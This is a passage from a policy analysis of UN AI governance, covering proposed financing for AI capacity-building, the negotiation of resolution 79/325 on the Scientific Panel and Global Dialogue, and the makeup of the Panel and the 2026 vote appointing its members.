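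After the chairs removed the fund in July, its supporters regained a little of what they had lost. The July draft invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The final Compact requests them and says they should take into account the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund. But it also specifies that the options must be voluntary, and it no longer says the investment in capacity should go "especially" to developing countries.

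The Secretary-General responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries, labelled "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little data and few experts, and most have no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries are running early trials in fields such as health and farming. At the top of the scale, tier 4 countries develop their own foundation models.

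The report proposes that every country have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning some skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national strategy and links to international work. It suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. That is 10 to 30 times the sum in the zero draft. The likely recipients are mostly the least developed, landlocked and small island states, where private investors see little prospect of a return.

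Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding, and the report lists several ways to add to it. Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate. Other ideas include donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that invest the savings in AI.

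The report supports the idea of small contributions with the example of Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That is an average of about $130 million a year, so a similar scheme would take more than seven years to raise $1 billion. The proposed fund could take longer, because technology companies would be free to give nothing, whereas passengers have to pay the airline charge.

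The report names no government, company or foundation that had pledged money to the fund. It lists much larger plans elsewhere, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, which a summit in Rwanda had resolved to create, and €200 billion of investment in the European Union. But it warns that several recent announcements did not identify the source of the money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

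For the capacity network, the Secretary-General invited governments to set up centres and offer them to a UN-supported group. This is close to the Advisory Body's recommendation, but each centre would need a host willing to pay for it. The report names no members of the network. UN agencies already run related programmes, such as ITU's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners and offers online courses.

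The evidence that such programmes work is weaker than the report implies. The report states that over 87% of graduates of a German course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But a national strategy is the work of a whole government, and some of these countries would probably have written one without the course.

When the Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, it again postponed a decision on funding. Rahimi-Midani (2025), an environmental scientist, criticised the resolution in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* for acknowledging large gaps in capacity without committing finance or training to close them. In July 2026, South Centre was still asking governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

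The UN's tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, marks the Compact's financing commitment as "Completed". This is accurate because the Compact asked only for a report, which the Secretary-General delivered.

### The fund beside one computing cluster

The original $100 million would have paid for about 1.4% of the $7 billion worth of hardware in Colossus, xAI's computing cluster. The $1 billion to $3 billion proposed in 2025 would pay for 14% to 43% of it, with nothing left for electricity, buildings or staff.

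The fund would also have to serve many countries. The UN classes 92 members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. An equal split would give each of them between $11 million and $33 million, enough to buy between 310 and 930 chips at Colossus's average hardware cost of about $35,000 per chip. Colossus has 200,000 chips. In practice, the fund would start with the countries in most need and spend much of its money on things other than chips, but no plausible division would let a recipient build frontier AI.

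The comparison with Colossus shows that the fund would not change who builds frontier AI, but its designers did not intend it to. The Advisory Body wrote that it would be unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain, and proposed instead "to put a floor under the AI divide". Adapting an existing model to a local language or checking its answers about crop diseases takes far less computing power than training a new one. A few million dollars could make a large difference to a ministry that has no computing equipment and nobody who can evaluate a model. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether the money would be well spent.

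### Why developing countries want capacity first

Developing-country governments often argue that they need capacity before their seats at the UN can be of much use. In its 2026 statement, the South Centre calls for developing countries to participate substantively in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. It says this depends partly on institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". A delegate whose government cannot do this has to rely on the developer's claims or another government's tests.

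The Secretary-General's five tiers reflect the same idea. The United Nations report describes countries as able to take part effectively in international dialogues on AI governance only from tier 1 upward. A tier 0 country would therefore have a seat and a vote but could not make full use of either. Many governments may be in a similar position, since 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

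Developing countries can still take part in UN negotiations with little AI capacity of their own. A vote in the General Assembly requires no computing power, and small missions can share drafting work through the G77. Negotiators wrote promises of geographic balance and equal representation into the Compact before any new money for AI had arrived. States can also borrow expertise, which the panel exists partly to provide. They need their own capacity more for gathering information, especially about harms at home. An international panel is unlikely to test every model in every national language, so a government that wants to know how a chatbot answers medical questions in Tigrinya may have to run its own tests.

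Critics could reply that money for capacity mainly helps foreign companies find customers. The Secretary-General's report gives this view some support, suggesting that companies could provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools" and describing neglected regions as future markets. For example, a health ministry might accept free credits from a cloud provider, build its patient records around that provider's model, and find it too expensive to switch when the credits run out. It would be using more AI but have less bargaining power. South Centre likewise warns that developing countries could become more dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their own data.

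The objection is right about some kinds of spending. The same ministry could instead use the money to hire people who compare several models in the local language, publish the failures and write conditions into the purchasing contract. It could also adapt a downloadable model and run it on its own computers. It could then bring evidence to an international meeting and credibly threaten to buy from someone else. Even so, its leverage would mainly be over the terms of sale in its own market. It would have no say over whether a developer trains a more dangerous model, and it could not test that model before release without the developer's permission.

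A fund's effect on influence would therefore depend on what it paid for. The Advisory Body's version explicitly included testing tools and solutions for governance and safety. The minimum capacity in the Secretary-General's version would help equip regulators, but its listed components do not include the ability to test models independently. A government could reach tier 1 with a strategy, a small data centre and several pilot projects that all run on systems it cannot check.

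The Secretary-General proposes a steering committee for the fund, made up of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of recipient countries. Independent technical panels would assess projects, and an advisory group would give civil society and smaller donors a voice "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The proposal does not specify how many seats recipient countries would have, or whether they could overrule a donor that wanted its contribution spent on its own country's products.

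## What developing countries asked for and got in resolution 79/325, 2025

In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, but left open who would control them, what they would produce and how the UN would pay for them. Governments negotiated these terms from January to August 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325. The G77 had asked for governments to guide the Panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) to produce policy recommendations. Under the resolution, governments can question the Panel but not direct it, and the Dialogue's only guaranteed product is a summary by its two chairs.

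### The G77's opening position

Philémon Yang, then president of the Assembly, chose two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, to lead the talks as co-facilitators. They chaired the first meeting on 17 January, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Co-facilitators write each draft after hearing what governments want, so they have to judge what everyone will accept. Iraq read out the G77's statements, and Kenya's diplomats negotiated for the group. The United Nations' official calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists 12 sessions for governments up to mid-June and two for companies, academics and civil society.

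On 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a Panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments and scientists jointly assess climate research. Government representatives would form a plenary, and states would elect a smaller leadership body, the bureau. Independent scientists would do the research in working groups. The group also wanted the Panel to commission studies where evidence was missing, particularly about developing countries.

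The co-facilitators responded on 28 February with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a list of ideas to guide the first draft. The paper proposed a selection committee to oversee the choice of experts, but no plenary. The experts could give early warnings and "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps". The Dialogue would have "connected" tracks for governments and for everyone else, and might absorb existing UN meetings.

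The Group of 77 (2025) rejected much of this on 14 March. It saw no need for a selection committee if states elected the bureau and scientists were chosen under published criteria. It wanted the two tracks kept separate, with governments leading on policy and others supplying technical and ethical advice. It also asked for full disclosure of funding and for fellowships or training, citing the IPCC's scholarships as a precedent. The group argued that the Dialogue should stay in one place because moving it every year could make it harder for developing countries to take part.

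### From the March draft to the August text

The table shows how three disputed points changed between the first full draft and the adopted text.

| Text | Governments' link to the Panel | Who chooses the experts | What the Dialogue produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Assembly elects 40 advisers | Secretary-General appoints 20 lead experts | Summary by its chairs |
| 15 May | Plenary on AI, twice a year | Committee of 20, half nominated by states | Summary, plus a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
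| 4 June | One Assembly session a year | Secretary-General proposes 40 names, Assembly appoints | Summary, plus a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| 24 June | Up to two Assembly sessions a year | As on 4 June | Summary, plus an Assembly resolution |
| 17 July | As on 24 June | As on 4 June, but with no mention of state nominations | Summary, plus a declaration negotiated by governments |
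| 26 August | As on 24 June | As on 4 June, with state nominations restored | Summary, plus an attempt at "common understandings" |

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the March draft with its own objections beside each paragraph. Under the draft, the Assembly would have divided the 40 advisers' seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, so Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would together have held 24. States would have had the most say over this committee, but it could only have contributed to what the Panel published, while the 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General would have overseen all of it.

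The May draft came closest to what the G77 wanted. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, describes a new Plenary on AI that would have met twice a year as a subsidiary of the Assembly. It would have discussed the Panel's work, given the Panel input and elected half of the committee that picked the experts, with the Secretary-General appointing the other half. It would still have been weaker than the IPCC's plenary, since the functions CADE lists don't include approving reports.

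On 4 June, 20 days after the previous draft, the co-facilitators issued a shorter version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* without the plenary or the appointment committee. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote that they had included "bridging proposals" where governments disagreed. The G77 replied that it could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, also disliked the draft, but for the opposite reason. It had welcomed the appointment committee and thought the new procedure gave states too much control.

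The United Nations draft of 24 June included several concessions to developing countries. It required balanced geographic representation on the Panel, added a possible second session with the Assembly each year, and listed access to AI applications and high-performance computing as topics for the Dialogue. Donors' contributions would be public. The draft also envisaged a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review. However, the Dialogue would alternate between Geneva and New York, contrary to the G77's position on the venue.

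By 17 July a negotiated declaration had replaced the separate resolution. The United Nations draft of that date also dropped the instruction to consider candidates nominated by governments, and it limited experts to two per employer or other affiliation instead of two per nationality. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The draft was evidently not accepted, since a fifth revision followed on 1 August, according to a copy of the UN's document list in the blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025). The text that the Assembly adopted on 26 August restored both the instruction on government nominations and the nationality limit.

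The August text replaces the declaration with a requirement that the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this the most significant change from the July draft and reports that the earlier idea of an Assembly resolution had proved contentious.

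The Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, Iran, a member of the group, called it regrettable that the bloc's key priorities had been "largely disregarded". Iran listed these priorities as the plenary, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome every two years and dedicated fellowships.

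The European Union was "not entirely satisfied", and Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution. The United States joined the consensus but rejected the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. It also said that governments did not need to agree on common understandings.

### The demands beside the final text

The next table compares the G77's February and March demands with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the official text of resolution 79/325. "Won" means the resolution contains what the group asked for, even if other governments also wanted it.

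| G77 demand | Final text | Paragraph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary of governments | Panel's Co-Chairs update the Assembly and hear views up to twice a year | 1(d) | Lost |
| Bureau elected by states | Panel elects its own Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs | 1(b) | Lost |
| No selection committee | Secretary-General recommends 40 names, Assembly appoints | 3 | Won |
| Fair geographic representation | "Balanced geographic representation", one Co-Chair from a developing country, at most two experts per nationality | 1, 1(b), 3 | Won |
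| Role for states in nominations | "Due consideration" to their nominees | 3 | Partly won |
| Annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports | One annual report, with thematic briefs if the Panel sees a need | 1(a) | Partly won |
| Power to commission studies | Panel synthesises and analyses existing research | 1(a) | Lost |
| Fellowships or training | Encouragement to UN agencies to offer assistance | 9 | Lost |
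| Transparent funding | Voluntary contributions "made public" | 11 | Won |
| Separate intergovernmental track | Governmental segment inside a mixed plenary, plus one round of intergovernmental consultations | 5, 8 | Partly won |
| No rotation of venue | Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York | 5 | Lost |
| No merger with existing meetings | Separate Dialogue, held beside existing conferences | 5 | Partly won |
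| Policy recommendations from the Dialogue | Co-Chairs' summary each year, one attempt at common understandings | 7, 8 | Partly won |
| Focus on sustainable development | Development goals and digital divides in the Dialogue's purpose | 4 | Won |
| No high-level review | Assembly "may" decide on the bodies' continuation during the 2027 review | 12 | Partly won |
| Dedicated office | Support from existing UN staff | 10 | Lost |

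The G77 did well on the Panel's membership and the Dialogue's purpose, but it lost almost every provision that would have given governments authority over the Panel. Counting the rows would therefore overstate its success. The Compact had followed the same pattern, with promises of representation growing stronger while the new bodies' duties shrank.

One of the G77's wins, the removal of the selection committee, may have backfired. The G77 opposed the committee in March because it wanted states to elect the Panel's leaders. By May, the proposal would have let states choose half of the committee's members, who would then pick the experts. The co-facilitators removed the committee in June, which left the choice to the Secretary-General, who recommends exactly as many people as there are seats. The Assembly can reject the list but cannot choose among candidates, and in February 2026 it appointed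 all 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended.

The right to nominate is similarly limited, since a state can put forward a good candidate but cannot ensure that the candidate is chosen. At the adoption, Britain said that, in its view, the nationality limit does not entitle any country to a place or give any government a role in designating members.

On the Dialogue, the G77 had to contend with business and civil society as well as other governments. ICC objected to calling the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" because this might suggest separate discussions. It preferred non-binding outcomes, so that participants could exchange experience without "negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital also urged governments to avoid outcomes that only states had negotiated.

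Their objections have some merit, because a track for governments alone would also exclude scientists and campaigners from developing countries. But an open meeting favours whoever can send the most people. A ministry with one official working on AI would struggle to follow parallel sessions, while a large AI developer could send a specialist to each. A meeting for governments would reduce that advantage, though the American and Chinese delegations would still have more staff than a small mission.

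### Should governments guide the Panel?

The G77's most important loss was the plenary, which developed countries resisted on principle. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the bloc wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, along with a larger role in nominating experts. Oweke says the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The G77 may have moderated its position, since a tenuous link is much less than the IPCC-style structure it proposed in February.

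The G77's argument is about legitimacy. A government is more likely to act on a scientific assessment if it helped choose the questions and thinks the people who wrote it understood its circumstances. For instance, a report on AI and employment that considers only office workers in rich countries would be of little use to a labour minister whose voters mostly farm or trade informally. With a plenary, that minister's government could have asked in advance for the report to cover farmers and informal traders.

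Developed countries saw the same channel as a way to interfere. Britain told the Assembly that members must act independently of governments and that credibility depends on "first ensuring scientific and technical excellence". A government that uses AI to monitor dissidents could, for example, try to keep a critic off the Panel or press for a chapter on surveillance to be cut to a paragraph. Some supporters of state control did little to calm this fear. Iran said that the selection of members "must remain firmly under the authority of member states". Rahimi-Midani thought this would undermine the Panel's intended independence.

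Oweke reports wide support on both sides for protecting the Panel from large technology firms, which fund much of AI research and steer it towards commercial uses. Member states also wanted UN agencies to have little influence over the Panel, because several have overlapping AI mandates and compete for shrinking donations. Governments therefore limited the UN to administrative help and declined to make its new digital office the sole secretariat.

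### How the climate and biodiversity bodies do it

Government involvement and scientific work can coexist, as they do in the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In both bodies, governments help define the questions, scientists assess the evidence and write the drafts, and governments review them. Governments then approve a summary for policymakers, but the experts remain responsible for the scientific conclusions.

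The plenary of all member states in each body also decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. Resolution 79/325 requires Panel members to disclose their interests but doesn't specify how to adopt the remaining rules. Oweke attributes this gap to governments that could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In practice, much was left to the 40 Panel members, who chose their own working groups and editorial arrangements in 2026.

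This government involvement takes time. According to Oweke, an IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years and an IPBES cycle three. On those timetables, a Panel appointed in February 2026 would complete its first assessment in 2032 or 2033 under the climate model, and in 2029 under the biodiversity model. A six-year assessment of frontier AI would mostly describe systems no longer in use. The Panel published a preliminary report less than five months after its appointment.

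Plenaries cause only part of the delay. Long cycles also allow repeated scientific review, which the Panel's thematic briefs will get less of. The May draft did not list approving a summary, the slowest political step, among the plenary's functions. Governments could have discussed priorities twice a year while the scientists kept to an annual schedule. The need for speed, though a good reason to reject a copy of the IPCC, was therefore a weaker reason to reject the May draft.

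Appointments were a more serious problem. The G77 has a large majority in the UN, so it could have elected all ten state-chosen members of the appointment committee if the plenary had decided by vote and the group had stayed together. That would have given developing countries real power over who assessed the evidence, but it would also have given some of that power to China, where some frontier AI developers are based.

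The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) recommended one intermediate design, a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four working groups. The council could have advised without a meeting of the whole membership, but it would have excluded 153 states at any given time.

### Influence lost and credibility kept

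The Assembly tried out its substitute for a plenary on 19 June 2026, when the Panel's Co-Chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed governments in New York. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), another automatic transcript, records speaking limits of five minutes for groups and three for single countries. Speaking for the G77, Uruguay asked what the Panel would recommend to make access to technology more equal, how to make financing predictable, and how to overcome intellectual property barriers. It also said written answers would be useful.

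In some of these questions, governments asked for more than the Panel may give. The G77 hoped for "concrete and actionable recommendations", but paragraph 1(a) requires the annual report to be "non-prescriptive", a word that first appeared in the 4 June draft. The EU asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings called for action "without overstepping its mandate". The meeting took place 12 days before the preliminary report was due, too late for governments to influence it much. They may have more influence on the first full report, which the Panel plans for 2027.

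A plenary would have given developing countries a regular, formal way to set the Panel's questions. A three-minute speaking slot is a poor replacement, so they did lose influence over the agenda. How much they lost depends on what else a plenary would have allowed. The United States and China would have had seats too, and if the plenary had worked by consensus, either could have held up a sensitive inquiry into its own companies. The IPCC's approval procedures have become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter, Oweke notes, and AI is no less contested.

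An independent Panel may be worth more to a state that builds no frontier AI than one supervised by governments. If the Panel found that developers were releasing models without adequate tests in African languages, a health ministry in Addis Ababa could cite the finding against a supplier. The finding would carry less weight if governments had bargained over its wording, and the ministry would have few experts of its own to rely on instead. Ressa told the Assembly that independence had been contentious in the negotiations because the global South knows what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect. Independence also protects the Panel from influence by governments that host the developers.

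The refusal to let the Panel commission studies is harder to defend. It did nothing for scientific independence, and it harms developing countries most, because existing research comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. The Panel can only synthesise this research, so its work will have the same gaps. It can point them out, but the resolution gives it no mandate to commission research that would fill them.

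The limit suited business, since ICC had asked for a clear statement that the Panel "does not conduct new research". ICC had also proposed removing "model biases" from the subjects the Panel would identify. The final text confines the Panel to existing research and doesn't mention model biases, although there is no evidence that ICC's requests were the reason. The Panel can still cover bias under the broad heading of risks and impacts.

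Fellowships would not have threatened the Panel's independence either. A few dozen young researchers from countries without AI laboratories could have helped the Panel with literature in their own languages, then taken that experience back to their ministries. Developed countries could argue that their position on the plenary protected the science, but the main issue with fellowships and commissioned studies was money.

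### Military AI and existing resources

The opening paragraph of the resolution limits the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The Compact already had this scope. In the 4 June draft, the phrase described only the Compact. The 24 June draft applied it to the new resolution, and the 17 July draft extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

Limiting the Panel to civilian AI excludes a subject the Advisory Body had accused small groups of countries of neglecting. A country at war could not ask the Panel whether an AI system that selects bombing targets makes more mistakes than human analysts. Russia, which welcomed the limit, pointed to other forums, including a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. But a group on autonomous weapons may not cover software that only advises an officer, and neither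 forum gives states the regular, independent scientific assessment that the Panel will provide for civilian AI.

Global Partners Digital feared that the limit would exclude the many frontier systems that have both civilian and military uses. The wording refers to AI "for military purposes", so it doesn't require excluding every system an army might use. The Panel could presumably assess a model that finds flaws in hospital software even if a military hacking unit also uses it, but it could not assess what the unit does with it. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny of a system would have an incentive to call its use military.

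The March draft requested that the Secretary-General set up a secretariat drawing on the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO. The phrase "within existing resources" entered the text on 4 June, and paragraph 10 of the final resolution requests only "appropriate Secretariat support", within existing resources and mandates. The new wording removed any guarantee of new staff or of the dedicated office that the G77 had suggested in February.

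Just before the adoption, a UN official told the Assembly that the activities the Secretariat could price would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 in each later year. Other costs depended on meetings that nobody had yet planned. The figures left out travel and daily allowances for experts and participants, which the Secretariat assumed voluntary contributions would cover. The Secretariat also warned that its ability to carry out the mandate would depend on having enough cash, and said it might still ask the Assembly for an additional appropriation for 2026.

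Relying on donations for travel affects poorer countries most. A wealthy government can pay to send a delegation to Geneva one year and New York the next, but an official from Malawi may need a sponsor each time, and paragraph 11 only encourages donors to provide one. The scientists also need sponsors. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that a meeting in Madrid that April had been vital to the preliminary report, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

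Paragraph 11 lists the private sector among the possible donors. The resolution does not limit how much a company may give or exclude any company from giving, so the G77's success on transparency is more valuable than it looks. An AI developer could pay for a meeting of the scientists who assess its products, as long as the contribution was made public.

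## Who sits on the Panel, and the vote to appoint them, 2025–2026

Because Resolution 79/325 kept governments from directing the Panel, it matters a great deal who its 40 members are and who employs them. Nineteen are citizens of G77 countries, counting China. At least six of the nineteen work at universities in rich countries, and none may take instructions from their home governments. The United States forced a vote on the Panel's appointment in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2.

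### From 2,600 candidates to 40 names

Candidates could apply from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) sought specialists in AI, in its uses in fields such as health and farming, and in related subjects such as ethics and law. It required applications in English and offered no pay. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 was appointed. The 40 members hold 37 nationalities, so over 100 countries had applicants but have no one on the Panel.

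An unpaid post is easier to accept for someone whose employer allows the work. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that most members were attending two or three Panel meetings a week. A professor at a wealthy university can fit that around research more easily than a lecturer teaching five courses or a consultant who charges by the day can fit it around their work. The language rule may also have put off people in French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa. The FAQ does not break down applications by country, so outsiders can't tell whether people in poor countries applied less often or applied and were not chosen.

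Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's new digital office. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres described their review as independent. But all three run their own AI programmes and later supplied staff to the Panel's secretariat. At least one government nominee was appointed, an expert whom Russia had put forward and about whom Ukraine later complained.

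Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable development think tank. The Assembly voted eight days later. The list had 19 women and 21 men and stayed within the limit of two people per nationality or employer. Rahimi-Midani had feared that this limit might exclude world-class talent. Only China, Germany and the United States have two citizens each on the list. Two universities, Princeton and ETH Zürich, also reached the limit.

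### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus and might have appointed its members the same way if the United States had not asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN (2026), 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

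The other 72 of the 193 member states, or 37%, cast no vote. Some may have had nobody in the room, and others may have wanted to avoid offending either side. A few may have lost their vote because they owed the UN too much money. That penalty came up at the same meeting, when the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to reduce their arrears. About 60 UN members are outside the G77, so at least a dozen of the 72 must have belonged to it, and probably many more did.

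If all 72 countries that cast no vote had opposed the list, it would still have passed by 117 to 74. But with so many not voting, the result does not show that the whole developing world actively supported the list. The Group of 77 had told the meeting that it backed the list and regretted the vote, yet two of its members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote for it. The UN's summary of the meeting records no explanation from either.

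Governments voted on the list of 40 as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one person. It supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank, whose links to Russian institutions it considered a potential conflict of interest.

### Why the United States objected

The United States joined the consensus on resolution 79/325 in August 2025, with reservations, but its position hardened within a month. At a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The UN launched the Dialogue in New York the next day. The United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on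 AI Governance Reveals*.

At the February vote, Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". Lovelace urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. Lovelace also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

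These objections stemmed from a plan to spread American technology. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains that the Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI and standards, and sees international rules as an obstacle to innovation and an opening for China. Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. He also dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as an "ideological fixation". A government that takes this view has little reason to want a UN assessment of such risks.

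Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied at the vote that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone. The G77 repeated its demand for international frameworks that fully include developing countries. China had answered Kratsios at the Security Council, where Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "unilateralism and protectionism" and artificial barriers to technology, an evident reference to American export controls. The UN replied that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

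The UN has the stronger argument about the Panel's present powers, since the Panel can only summarise existing research and the United States had itself led a UN resolution on AI two years earlier. The American objection is more convincing as a prediction, because a Panel finding that some kind of model was unsafe could one day support a shared standard. A government determined to prevent such standards would want to object early.

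The membership list gives little support to the worry about authoritarian influence. Three of the 40 members are Chinese or Russian citizens, and Iran's member, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Three members can't control what the report says, though they might be able to soften some of its wording because the Panel works by consensus. The complaint about secrecy is better founded. The UN has published its criteria, the number of applications and the names of the reviewers, but neither its FAQ nor Guterres's statement explains how the reviewers ranked candidates or why the successful ones were chosen over the others.

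American policy has since been less uniform than the rhetoric. Kratsios repeated in New Delhi on 20 February that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), but the United States still endorsed that summit's voluntary declaration. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that by June a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" but still opposed global standards. On those terms, a developing country might get some cooperation on fraud or hacking, but only if Washington chose it as a partner, and it would have no right to be consulted.

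### Nationality and workplace

The UN's *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality and a short profile, which usually names an employer. The table counts members by nationality and by employer. The last four rows overlap with the rows above them.

| Group of countries | Citizens on the Panel | Members who mainly work there |
|---|---|---|
| G77 countries other than China | 17 | 9 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
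| All other countries | 21 | 25 |
| Workplace unclear | – | 4 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Least developed countries | 4 | 1 |
| Small island developing states | 3 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 7 |

Six of the 17 G77 citizens work at universities in rich countries. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, for example, and Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada. Eight work mainly in their own countries, counting Ressa, who co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines but is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. The ninth person in the second column is Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The profiles of Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan do not give a location. If both work in G77 countries, the total in the second column would be 11.

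The count by nationality is the one that matters for the promise of "balanced geographic representation", and by that count developing countries did fairly well. Africa got eight seats, the number it would have had if the UN had divided the Panel equally among its five regional groups, as the March 2025 draft proposed for a separate committee of advisers. Latin America and the Caribbean got only four. Western Europe and others got 15, or 38% of the seats, though they make up 15% of the UN's members.

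Some of the least represented countries gained less. The four citizens of least developed countries come from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda, all in Africa, so least developed countries in Asia, such as Nepal and Cambodia, have no member. The small island states represented are Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore, which has a far stronger technology sector than most small island states. No member comes from a Pacific island. Seven members are citizens of the 118 states that the Advisory Body found had taken part in none of the seven initiatives it examined. Those states make up 61% of UN members but hold 18% of the Panel's seats.

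The count by workplace instead shows where members earn their salaries, which colleagues they talk to, and which systems and data they see every day. A researcher in St. Louis may know little about how a clinic in Basseterre uses chatbots, even with strong family ties there. The limit of two members per nationality does not apply to where members work, so the Panel has only two US citizens but at least seven members who work in the United States.

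A member's workplace can also be a misleading guide to their ties to developing countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg who co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Tadesse works in Africa and his partners include governments and charities, but his employer is an American company. Many of the best-equipped laboratories are in rich countries, so requiring members to live in their home countries would have excluded some of the developing world's strongest candidates.

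Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies: Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The least developed countries also have four members, including Tadesse. Tony Oweke, the former G77 negotiator, doubts in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Panel can stay free of industry influence with these company employees on it, and notes that some of the companies face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unwelcome research. These members also bring inside knowledge of how companies build and test models.

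### Personal capacity and conflicts of interest

All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's members did, and have the legal status of UN experts on mission. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about Panel work from any government "or other source". The promise covers employers as well as states, so Tadesse may not take instructions from either Microsoft or Ethiopia on what to write about Microsoft's models.

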